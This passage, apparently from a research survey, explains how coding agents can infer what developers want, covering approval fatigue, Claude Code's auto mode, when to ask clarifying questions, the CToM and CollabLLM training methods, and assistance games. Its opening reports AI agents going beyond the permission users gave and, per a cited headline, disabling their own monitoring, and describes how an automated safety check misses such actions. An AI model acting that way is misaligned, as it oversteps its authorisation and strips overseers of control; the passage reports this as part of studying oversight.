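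In a test on 52 real actions in which agents had gone too far, a check designed to catch such actions let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had given (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

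### Approval fatigue

As a safeguard, Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. People who see dozens of such prompts a day stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

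Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would.

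Suppose the coding agent asks "May I delete these tests?" and the developer always approves a deletion they want but stops an unwanted one only 13.6 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth −2.9 instead of 9. If the developer stops only 5 per cent of unwanted deletions, asking is worth −4.1, slightly less than deleting without asking, because the burden of the prompt outweighs the harm it prevents. A developer might well be more alert to the loss of their own tests, but the value of asking still depends heavily on how much attention they give to the answer.

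Many users had already found ways around the approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now reviews actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

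The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the people or their tasks may explain part of that gap. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

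Auto mode reduces the number of permission prompts, but it gives the agent no information about what the developer wants. An easily reversed deletion may pass auto mode's check even if the developer wanted a repair. The agent still has to recognise when it is worth asking about the goal.

### A few questions at the right time

Every question interrupts someone, and some ask for information the person would rather keep private. The harm may also grow faster than the number of questions. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to each question, which they acknowledge is a simplification, but even then the benefit first rises and then falls as the fixed number of questions increases. If the agent asks separately about each of twelve failing tests, the total penalty is 12, which is more than the value of the whole job. Training agents to ask more questions can also lower their task scores,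 as happened in a case described in the next section.

These objections apply less to an agent that chooses its questions well. On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. Some of the advantage came from examples of other users' preferences, but even without them REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked, with about one eleventh of the questions. Letting models reason for longer did not produce the same judgement, and in the tests on ambiguous questions those models asked very little.

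People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap may instead arise because plans contain more to object to. Still, a plan such as "I plan to delete these twelve export tests and repair the other four" gives the developer a real decision, which a prompt to run one command usually does not.

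The best time to ask depends on what information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points during the work. The figures below are from one set of short tool-use tasks and give the share that an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
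|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal late was no better than never learning it, presumably because most of the work had already gone in the wrong direction. The samples are small (only 18 combinations of task and model for goals), and the pattern did not hold everywhere. In simulated office work, it made no clear difference when the agent learned a missing goal. In code repair, the task closest to the developer's request, learning the goal early raised success from 0.46 to 0.86, and learning it near the end still raised it to 0.71.

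Left to themselves, the models asked too late or not at all. In 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of sessions and Claude in 11 per cent, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that GPT-5.2's questions did harm. The coding agent can run the failing tests and read the project's history without interrupting anyone. It should then ask about the export tests before it changes them, when the answer can still save the most work.

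## Predicting how the person will respond

Suppose the developer has told the coding agent to leave the export tests alone for now. The agent fixes the other four failing tests and is about to present a single 900-line change. According to its notes, this developer likes changes they can review in five minutes, so the agent could predict that they will ask it to split this one up. If it does so first, the developer doesn't have to read the long version, ask for a split and wait for a second attempt. A correct prediction can also shorten the wait for the next answer. The system in *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) predicts the person's reply and starts preparing its answer before the reply arrives. Good predictions reduced its delay in a game of Twenty Questions.

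Many of the corrections developers give coding agents look predictable. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38 per cent of them, the agent had broken a rule the developer had stated, so it could have foreseen the objection from the conversation. In 27 per cent, the agent had misread the developer's intent, and 44 per cent of those misreadings followed a request that left out something important. In those cases, asking would often have worked better than predicting. A language model assigned these categories and matched experts' labels about four times in five, so the percentages are approximate.

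Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how often a model can fix a reply without seeing the user's complaint. They asked two models to improve 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints in real chats. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70 per cent of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89 per cent after seeing it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B managed 26 and 53 per cent. These figures come from an automated judge that agreed only weakly with a human check. The test also drew only on the 47.9 per cent of complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It left out cases in which the agent has to know the person, such as a user who wanted a pasta recipe to be vegan.

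Language models rarely predict replies well without training for it. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), 11 open models answered a question and then wrote the user's next message. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 97 per cent of a set of school maths problems, but when the Qwen3.5 models generated their most likely continuation, they almost never wrote a message that responded to the answer. Some repeated the original question. Sampling with more randomness raised the rate to 22 per cent for one model, so it had some of the ability. Larger models were not reliably better.

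### Ask, draft or commit

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict the user's reply and to revise its work before the user sees it. At each turn their method, CToM, has the assistant write a short plan and choose one of three actions. "Ask" sends the user a question. "Commit" submits the last draft that the user saw and ends the conversation. "Draft" starts a cycle that the user does not see:

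1. The assistant writes a complete draft.
2. It writes the reply it expects to that draft, in the user's own voice.
3. A fixed set of rules labels the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied from its wording. A question mark counts as unsatisfied, and so do words such as "wrong", "still" and "instead".
4. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant writes a new draft with its earlier drafts and predictions in view. After three revisions it shows the latest draft whatever reply it expects.

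"Can you split this up?" would trigger a revision because it contains a question mark. The rules don't check the work. Zeng and colleagues wrote them using simulated replies to maths answers. On those same replies, the rules labelled 95.6 per cent of replies to wrong answers as unsatisfied, but also 19.6 per cent of replies to right answers. If a quarter of first drafts were wrong and the assistant predicted every reply perfectly, it would revise about 24 wrong drafts and 15 right ones out of every 100. The needless revisions take up none of the user's time, but each one could spoil a correct answer.

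### Learning from replies to discarded drafts

To train the predictions, the researchers need to know how the user would have replied to each draft, but the user answers only the one the assistant shows. After the conversation, the training program therefore gives each discarded draft to the simulated user, a second language model, and records its reply. These replies serve only as training targets, and the assistant does not see them while it works. A real developer would have to comment on every discarded draft, which would take more of the developer's time than the method saves.

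The prediction loss measures how improbable the assistant found the reply. For a reply of *n* tokens, it is:

loss = −(1/*n*) × log P(reply | conversation and drafts so far)

If the reply is "Please split this up" and the assistant gives each of the four words a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each word a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over all drafts, whether they were shown or discarded.

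An alternative is to train the model on a judge's score of how realistic each predicted reply sounds. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two approaches on human conversations. Training on the judge's score raised that score but made the model worse at predicting what people really said, while training on the probability of real replies made it better. This supports CToM's choice of loss, although CToM's targets come from a simulated user.

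### Rewarding the result and charging for effort

The prediction loss teaches the assistant to foresee replies but not to do good work. For that, Zeng and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and learns from a reward for each attempt:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

The task score is between 0 and 1. In maths it is 1 if the assistant shows the right answer, in coding it is the share of tests that the program passes, and in writing it measures how much of the wording matches a reference document. A satisfied prediction earns no reward in itself, which would invite flattery. Effort combines the number of user turns with the length of the messages that each side sends, and hidden drafts don't count:

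effort = *a* × (turns / maximum turns) + *b* × (user tokens / budget) + *c* × (assistant tokens / budget)

The three weights add up to 1, and neither token ratio can exceed 1. For example, the weights could be 0.5 for turns, 0.3 for user tokens and 0.2 for assistant tokens. A conversation that uses 3 of 10 turns, 20 per cent of the user's token budget and 50 per cent of the assistant's then has an effort of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31. This lowers the reward by about 0.003, which is so small next to a maths score of 0 or 1 that it can only affect the ranking of conversations with the same score. CToM itself uses weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

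In a tie, however, it has its full effect. The training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs four conversations on the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all four conversations solve the maths problem, three with an effort of 0.31 and one with four extra turns and an effort of 0.51. The rewards differ by only 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the short conversations an advantage of +0.5 and the long one −1.5. The advantages would be exactly the same if all four conversations were equally short and one gave a wrong answer. So when conversations tie on correctness, training discourages a long one as strongly as it would otherwise discourage a wrong one.

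Each update to the model combines the reward and the prediction loss. The reward supplies one number per conversation, while the prediction loss supplies a signal for every token of every reply, so it could easily dominate the update. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues cap the prediction loss's gradient (the change it would make to the model's parameters) at half the size of the reward's. For example, if the prediction gradient is twice as large as the reward's, the program multiplies it by 0.25 before adding the two.

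### What the predictions added

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the much larger Qwen3-32B played the user. Only the simulated user had the correct answer in maths, the full specification in coding, and the author's notes in writing. It could say that a step was wrong or answer a question, but it could not give the assistant the solution. The last four versions in the table below all use the hidden cycle. The reply columns count the user's messages after the opening request, excluding conversations that had none.

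| Version | Maths score | Coding score | Writing score | User replies, coding | User replies, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained assistant | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 | not compared | not compared |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 | not compared | not compared |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 2.57 | 3.89 |
| CToM without prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 2.78 | 4.69 |
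| CToM without effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| CToM without either | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 | 3.29 | 4.79 |

CToM solved 79.6 per cent of the maths problems, compared with 74.1 per cent for plain reinforcement learning. Without the prediction loss it solved 77.8 per cent, so learning to predict replies accounts for only part of the gain. The remaining 1.8 points are about the size of the standard error. In coding, the hidden cycle improved on plain reinforcement learning only with the prediction loss. The more persuasive evidence is that the prediction loss raised the score in all six comparisons, which covered three kinds of task, each with and without the effort penalty. The reported errors do not include variation between training runs, so some of these differences may change if someone repeats the training.

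With the same reward, the prediction loss also reduced the number of user replies by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing, but made almost no difference in maths. Removing the effort penalty raised the maths score further, to 82.2 per cent, but the assistant's visible messages grew longer and every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit. Which version a developer would prefer depends on whether they care more about getting the best result or having the fewest interruptions.

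The predictions became more accurate. The word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 per cent in coding, from 11 to 36 per cent in writing and from 12 to 20 per cent in maths. Reinforcement learning without the prediction loss left all three at 16 per cent or less. A language model that compared meaning instead of wording scored the trained predictions between 42 and 47 out of 100, so the assistant still often failed to predict what the user would say.

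Zeng and colleagues also tried to make the assistant ask more questions. After ordinary training, questions made up 0 per cent of its choices in maths, 3 per cent in coding and 33 per cent in writing. A bonus for varying its actions raised these shares to 22, 21 and 46 per cent. Scores fell from 79.6 to 72.6 in maths, from 51.1 to 48.9 in coding and from 19.1 to 18.8 in writing, but only the fall in maths is clearly larger than the error. Asking a question in maths mostly wastes a turn, because the problem already contains everything the assistant needs. The bonus also rewarded variety whether or not a question was useful, so the result is not evidence against asking well-chosen questions.

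The low share of questions in coding may depend on the simulated user, which responded to each flawed program by naming the most important mismatch it could find. Showing it a draft was therefore often as informative as asking a question, but a real developer may overlook the flaw.

### Rewarding simulated conversations

CToM builds on *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that also looks ahead. *CollabLLM* rewards a reply for what happens after it. During training, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns beyond each candidate reply. The reward is the average quality of these simulated continuations. Quality combines task success, a penalty for length and a judge's score for how well the assistant engages the user.

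In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes code immediately and adds steps the user did not request, such as removing common words. The trained model first asks how the function should work. A reward for immediate helpfulness gives the code a higher score because it looks more complete, while CollabLLM's reward gives the question a higher score because the conversation that follows ends with code that passes every test.

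CollabLLM looks ahead only during training, and the finished assistant does not write down a prediction of the user's reply. CToM's assistant writes one in its hidden cycle, so a developer with access to that cycle could read the prediction and learn how the agent models them.

CollabLLM has the stronger evidence from people. In one study, 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants, without knowing which: the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM. Participants finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original model and 15.6 per cent sooner than with the prompted one. They rated the documents they wrote with CollabLLM 8.50 out of 10 on average, and 57 per cent of them gave at least 9, compared with 39 per cent for the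 original model. Only the participants rated the documents, so the study is better evidence of how they felt than of how well they wrote.

The participants' comments help to explain the ratings. One complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. Participants also complained about CollabLLM, including one who had to repeat information. CollabLLM showed a similar weakness in a separate test, where it asked for clarification of 28 per cent of the clear questions, compared with 10 per cent for the original model. It also asked for clarification of more of the ambiguous questions, 53 per cent compared with 16 per cent.

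### When a prediction is only a guess

The agent can predict that the developer will object to a 900-line change because its notes contain the reason, but they don't include the team's latest decision about the export feature. Zeng and colleagues warn that when only the user has the missing information, a predicted reply is a guess, and an assistant that revises based on it becomes overconfident. Their prompt for coding tasks tells the assistant that a predicted reply does not confirm anything. In CToM, a wrong guess leads to a poor draft, which the user can still correct, but a coding agent that deleted files while drafting would have acted on approval it had made up.

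A single predicted reply also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. If an agent puts the probability that the developer will approve of deleting the tests at 0.54 and writes down only the likeliest reply, it will always expect approval and be wrong 46 per cent of the time. It could instead generate several replies and ask the developer when those replies conflict. CToM uses its predictions only to revise drafts, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how predictions might help the assistant decide when to ask.

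Some of what determines a person's reply never appears in the conversation. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations between 1,058 people and language models, along with the people's private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. Leading models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. Supplying the thoughts improved predictions of what the person would do next by a relative 41.7 per cent. Better training cannot achieve all of that improvement, because a model can learn some of these thoughts only by asking.

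No one has yet tested CToM with real users, which Zeng and colleagues call the most important next step. The same model played the user in training and in the tests, so the assistant may have learned that model's habits rather than people's. Simulated users can differ a good deal from real ones. In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), even a simulator built from a developer's own recorded session scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to that developer's replies.

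### Knowing what someone wants and failing to use it

An accurate prediction helps only if the agent acts on it well. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four techniques that improve language models' scores on tests about what story characters believe to models helping simulated users. None brought a statistically significant gain in maths, coding or document editing. Automated scores for emotional support improved for GPT-4o, but 100 people who compared the models' replies in conversations about personal problems showed no consistent preference.

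*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where the failure can occur. In its experiment, two copies of a language model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own private priorities, but in some runs the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. A score of 0 means a side did no better than by walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

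| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's result rose by 0.069, well outside the margin of error, and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is less certain, but the information clearly did not help the seller. The informed agents had understood the information. Midway through a negotiation, roughly 70 per cent of the priorities they attributed to the other side in their reasoning were correct. But the sellers then tended to offer what the buyer wanted without asking for anything of similar value in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much price mattered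 to them.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making both agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13 to 20 per cent. CToM also imposes a fixed structure, since an unsatisfied prediction forces a revision. Its structure may have been more useful because CToM is trained with rewards for the outcome of the whole conversation, whereas the negotiators were only prompted.

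The sellers' habit would often be harmless in a coding agent working with its own developer, since giving the developer what they want is usually its job. It would matter if the developer sent the agent to negotiate the future of the export feature with another team. The agent might correctly work out that the other team cares most about keeping the twelve export tests, then agree to keep them all without asking that team to help maintain them.

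## Allowing for what the person expects of the agent

Just as the agent predicts how the developer will respond, the developer predicts what the agent will do and may word requests accordingly. Someone who thinks the agent deletes tests too readily may write "fix the failing tests and keep them all", while someone who trusts its judgement may write "clean up" and leave the rest to it. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) cites experiments in which people adjusted their wording to how competent they thought their partner was, whether a person or a computer. A request is therefore evidence of both what the developer wants and what they expect the agent to do.

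### What the choice of words reveals

So far, the priors of 0.7 for repair and 0.3 for deletion have included whatever the agent could tell from the request. To see what the choice of words adds, we can treat these priors as the agent's estimate before it considers why the developer chose those words, and ignore the click on the list of removed features. We also assume that the developer had only two phrases to choose from, "fix the failing tests", which fits only repair, and "clean up the failing tests", which fits both goals.

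Taken literally, "clean up" rules nothing out, so the probability of deletion stays at 0.30. But a developer who wanted repair could have written "fix", which would not describe deletion, so the choice of "clean up" makes deletion more likely.

The Rational Speech Acts model turns this reasoning into a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe it in three layers:

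1. A literal listener gives equal probability to every meaning that the words fit. On hearing "fix", this listener is certain of repair. On hearing "clean up", it gives each goal 0.5.
2. A speaker prefers words from which the literal listener would recover the right meaning, and avoids words that take more effort.
3. A pragmatic listener, here the coding agent, works back from the speaker's words to the goal with Bayes' rule.

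The formula for the speaker is:

P(words | goal) ∝ exp(α × (log P_literal(goal | words) − cost(words)))

α measures how strongly the speaker favours the clearer phrase, much as β measured how reliably the developer opened the more useful file. If the two phrases take equal effort and α = 1, a developer who wants repair gives "fix" a weight of 1 and "clean up" a weight of 0.5, and so writes "clean up" a third of the time. A developer who wants deletion always writes it.

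P(delete | "clean up") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/3) = 0.56

| How the agent thinks the developer chooses words | Chance of "clean up" if they want repair | P(delete) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the choice of words | not used | 0.30 |
| At random among true phrases | 1/2 | 0.46 |
| In proportion to clarity (α = 1) | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| With a strong preference for clarity (α = 3) | 1/9 | 0.79 |

In this example, the phrase multiplies the odds of deletion by 2^α + 1. An agent that assumed the developer was perfectly calculating would become certain of deletion after two vague words.

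The answer also depends on which other phrases the agent thinks the developer considered. If they could equally well have written "delete the failing tests", then each goal had one exact phrase and one vague one, so "clean up" favours neither and the probability of deletion returns to 0.30. If "delete" sounds drastic enough to halve that phrase's weight, the probability is 0.39. A coding agent has to guess which phrases the developer considered, whereas linguists can specify them in an experiment.

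Overestimating how carefully a person chose their words becomes dangerous when other evidence points the same way. Given the same words and the click on the list of removed features, with β = 3, an agent that assumes α = 3 reaches a probability of 0.987, while one that assumes a random choice among true phrases reaches 0.945. With the values used earlier for asking and acting, deleting without asking is better only above 0.967, so the first agent would delete the tests and the second would ask.

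### Wording as evidence of what the person expects

Unlike the literal listener in these calculations, the real agent has a history with the developer. If the developer expects this agent to read "clean up" as repair 80 per cent of the time, they have less reason to choose "fix" when they want repair. With α = 1, hearing "clean up" then raises the agent's probability that they want deletion only to 0.49. If they expect the agent to read it as repair only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has just deleted three export tests, they would usually avoid the phrase when they wanted repair. Hearing it then raises the probability to 0.72.

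The agent may not know which of these expectations the developer has. If it considers them equally likely, "clean up" raises the probability that the developer expects a cautious agent from 0.50 to 0.59, and "fix" lowers it to 0.40. One request is weak evidence, but a change in wording right after a mistake, such as the added "and don't delete anything", is stronger evidence.

### Putting the person's model into the problem

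Interactive POMDPs apply the same idea to a whole series of actions. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possibility. The interactive version, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, adds the other party's model to that hidden state. *NestRL* writes it as:

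interactive state = state of the environment × model of the other party

For the coding agent, the environment includes which tests fail and which features are still in use. The model of the developer includes what they want, what they believe about the agent, and how they change their behaviour in response to it. The agent cannot observe any of this directly, so it updates its beliefs as the developer acts. It also has to plan for how its own actions will change both the project and the developer's beliefs about it.

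The definition could go on forever. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) explains that a person who predicts a computer's response needs to model the computer's model of the person, and the computer needs to model the person's model of the computer. Interactive POMDPs avoid this endless regress by starting from a level-0 party, which reasons only about the environment. A level-1 party has beliefs about level-0 partners, and a level-2 party has beliefs about level-1 partners. These levels measure how deeply a party reasons, unlike the earlier ranking of user models.

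Each layer of beliefs about beliefs multiplies the computation, which is one reason to stop early. If the agent considers ten kinds of developer, each with one of ten views of the agent, it has 100 combinations to track, and another layer of ten makes 1,000. In realistic problems the beliefs are probabilities, and even level 2 is too hard to solve exactly. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) also cites psychological evidence for stopping at level 2, since people rarely track beliefs about beliefs any deeper.

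### Why a person might teach the machine

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the assistance game a precise definition. The person and the machine both see the state of the world *s* and each other's actions, and both receive the reward:

*R*(*s*, person's action, machine's action; θ)

θ stands for what the person wants. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible value, so it benefits from learning θ. The person benefits from helping it learn, because their reward depends on what the machine does later.

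In the paper's example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

At θ = 0.49 the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that expects people to maximise their immediate reward would conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the machine concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

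Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid while the robot learned which places were valuable. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated these values better when the person chose routes to teach it than when the person simply collected the most reward. The robot did best when it expected the person to be moderately rational. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different goals would have led to the same route, so the person could not show which one was right.

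A developer might teach the coding agent by deleting one obsolete test and then leaving the rest to the agent. Letting the agent delete them all would be quicker, but the first deletion gives it an example to follow.

### When expecting a lesson goes wrong

An agent that expects people to teach it can read too much into behaviour that isn't meant as a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take either route. A robot that expects such a person, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is allowed, lowers that probability to a third. A person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so a robot that expects teaching concludes that the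 grass is forbidden. That conclusion is badly wrong if the grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

The paper proves that this kind of mistake is never better than the reverse one. Write *U*(person, robot) for the result they share:

*U*(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ *U*(teaches, expects ordinary action) ≥ *U*(acts ordinarily, expects ordinary action) ≥ *U*(acts ordinarily, expects teaching)

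The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle step holds because the proof assumes that a person who teaches does at least as well with the ordinary robot as one who doesn't. So a robot that takes a teacher too literally does at least as well as one that looks for lessons from a person who isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch and learn from them. With people who played for themselves, the robot that expected teaching inferred the rewards less accurately than the ordinary robot, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, it had no advantage with people who were trying to teach. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of those people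 better than the ordinary model did, but simulating this mixture of people explained only part of the robot's poor performance. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help either, which shows that good predictions of behaviour do not guarantee good inferences about the goals behind it.

Teaching well may also be too demanding. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a person who teaches a robot optimally has to think about how it learns as well as about the task. So when the developer deletes a test by hand, the coding agent should treat the deletion as good evidence about that test, but ask before treating it as a rule for the whole export feature.

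### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

Earlier studies had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses one set in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The building area has 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A correct action earns one point and a wrong one loses a point.

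A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to stop placing them. Even after several adjustments, it built only about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, and the network learns from the procedure's choices. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

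The simulated player had to behave enough like a person for this to carry over to real people. Programs trained only to maximise the reward built houses much faster than people do and predicted people's moves badly. Programs that imitated 18 recorded sessions predicted moves well but built too slowly. Programs that combined imitation with search came close to people in both speed and moves, and training with them produced the best assistants.

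In a study, real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain about a very large number of goals. It is weaker evidence about allowing for what the player expects of the assistant, because the assistant learned to respond to a fixed model of the player. In the formal definition, the player's actions depend on the goal and the state of the building, and what the player thinks of the assistant is not represented separately. But half of the recorded sessions included a human helper, so the imitation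 may have captured some of this indirectly.

Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. They suggest treating chat messages as actions and describing a coding goal as a set of tests that the program should pass. The developer's request would need a different description, because it leaves open which tests should exist.

### Training with partners that adapt

An agent that has only met partners with fixed behaviour may fail when a partner adapts to it. *NestRL* studies this in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. Each salad needs ingredients from both sides of the kitchen, so neither cook can make one alone. Agents from five existing methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with partners that always made the same salad, but between 35 and 56 per cent of the time with new partners that adapted to them. Such pairs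 can get stuck because both cooks wait, or because both keep switching salads.

Training two agents together exposes each to a partner that adapts, but agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partners and only 18.75 per cent of the time with unfamiliar ones. They had apparently developed private signals unrelated to cooking. Even two agents that had settled on the same salad in separate training runs often failed when paired.

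Nested training avoids both problems by training one level at a time:

1. The researchers write three level-0 cooks. Each makes one particular salad and ignores its partner.
2. Level-1 cooks learn by working with these fixed cooks. Because they don't know at first which salad their partner will make, they learn to wait and follow.
3. The level-2 agent learns by working with ten level-1 cooks whose training has stopped. Because they tend to wait, it learns to choose first.

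A private signal needs two parties to learn it, and here only one learns at a time. The paper proves that no private signal can emerge in this setup if the hand-written cooks don't already use one and some strategy works with all the partners at each level.

The researchers trained six agent designs, including their own, with both the original method and the nested one. Every design succeeded more often with unfamiliar adaptive partners after nested training. Success rates ranged from 35 to 63 per cent with the original method and from 68 to 92 per cent with the nested one. Their own design improved from 63 to 82 per cent. The earlier abstract by Biswas and colleagues had reported 90 per cent for nested training and 57.5 per cent for the next best method, but it compared agents that differed in design as well as training, so it did not isolate the effect of the training as the newer comparison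 does.

In a harder kitchen, each partner could make only two of six salads. The agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched how its partner reacted, in effect asking whether its partner could use it. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for existing methods without nested training. When the first ingredient was unsuitable, however, the agent switched to something its partner could make in 61 per cent of cases, and only 21 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

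Twenty-five people then played with the nested agent and with the strongest existing agent. They delivered the salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0 per cent with the other. They also found the nested agent more adaptive, and their results with it improved over successive episodes. These results are more convincing than those from the tests with artificial cooks, whose adaptation came from the same kind of training.

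In this game, all salads are equally good and the partners only need to agree on one, but a developer cares whether the agent repairs the tests or deletes them. An agent that had learned to choose first and let its partner follow might coordinate smoothly with the developer while committing them both to the wrong choice.

### Acting so that the person can read the intention

An agent that goes first helps its partner only if the partner can tell what it is doing. Researchers call such behaviour legible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work on robot motion, by Dragan and Srinivasa in 2013, that models how an observer infers the robot's goal and chooses movements accordingly:

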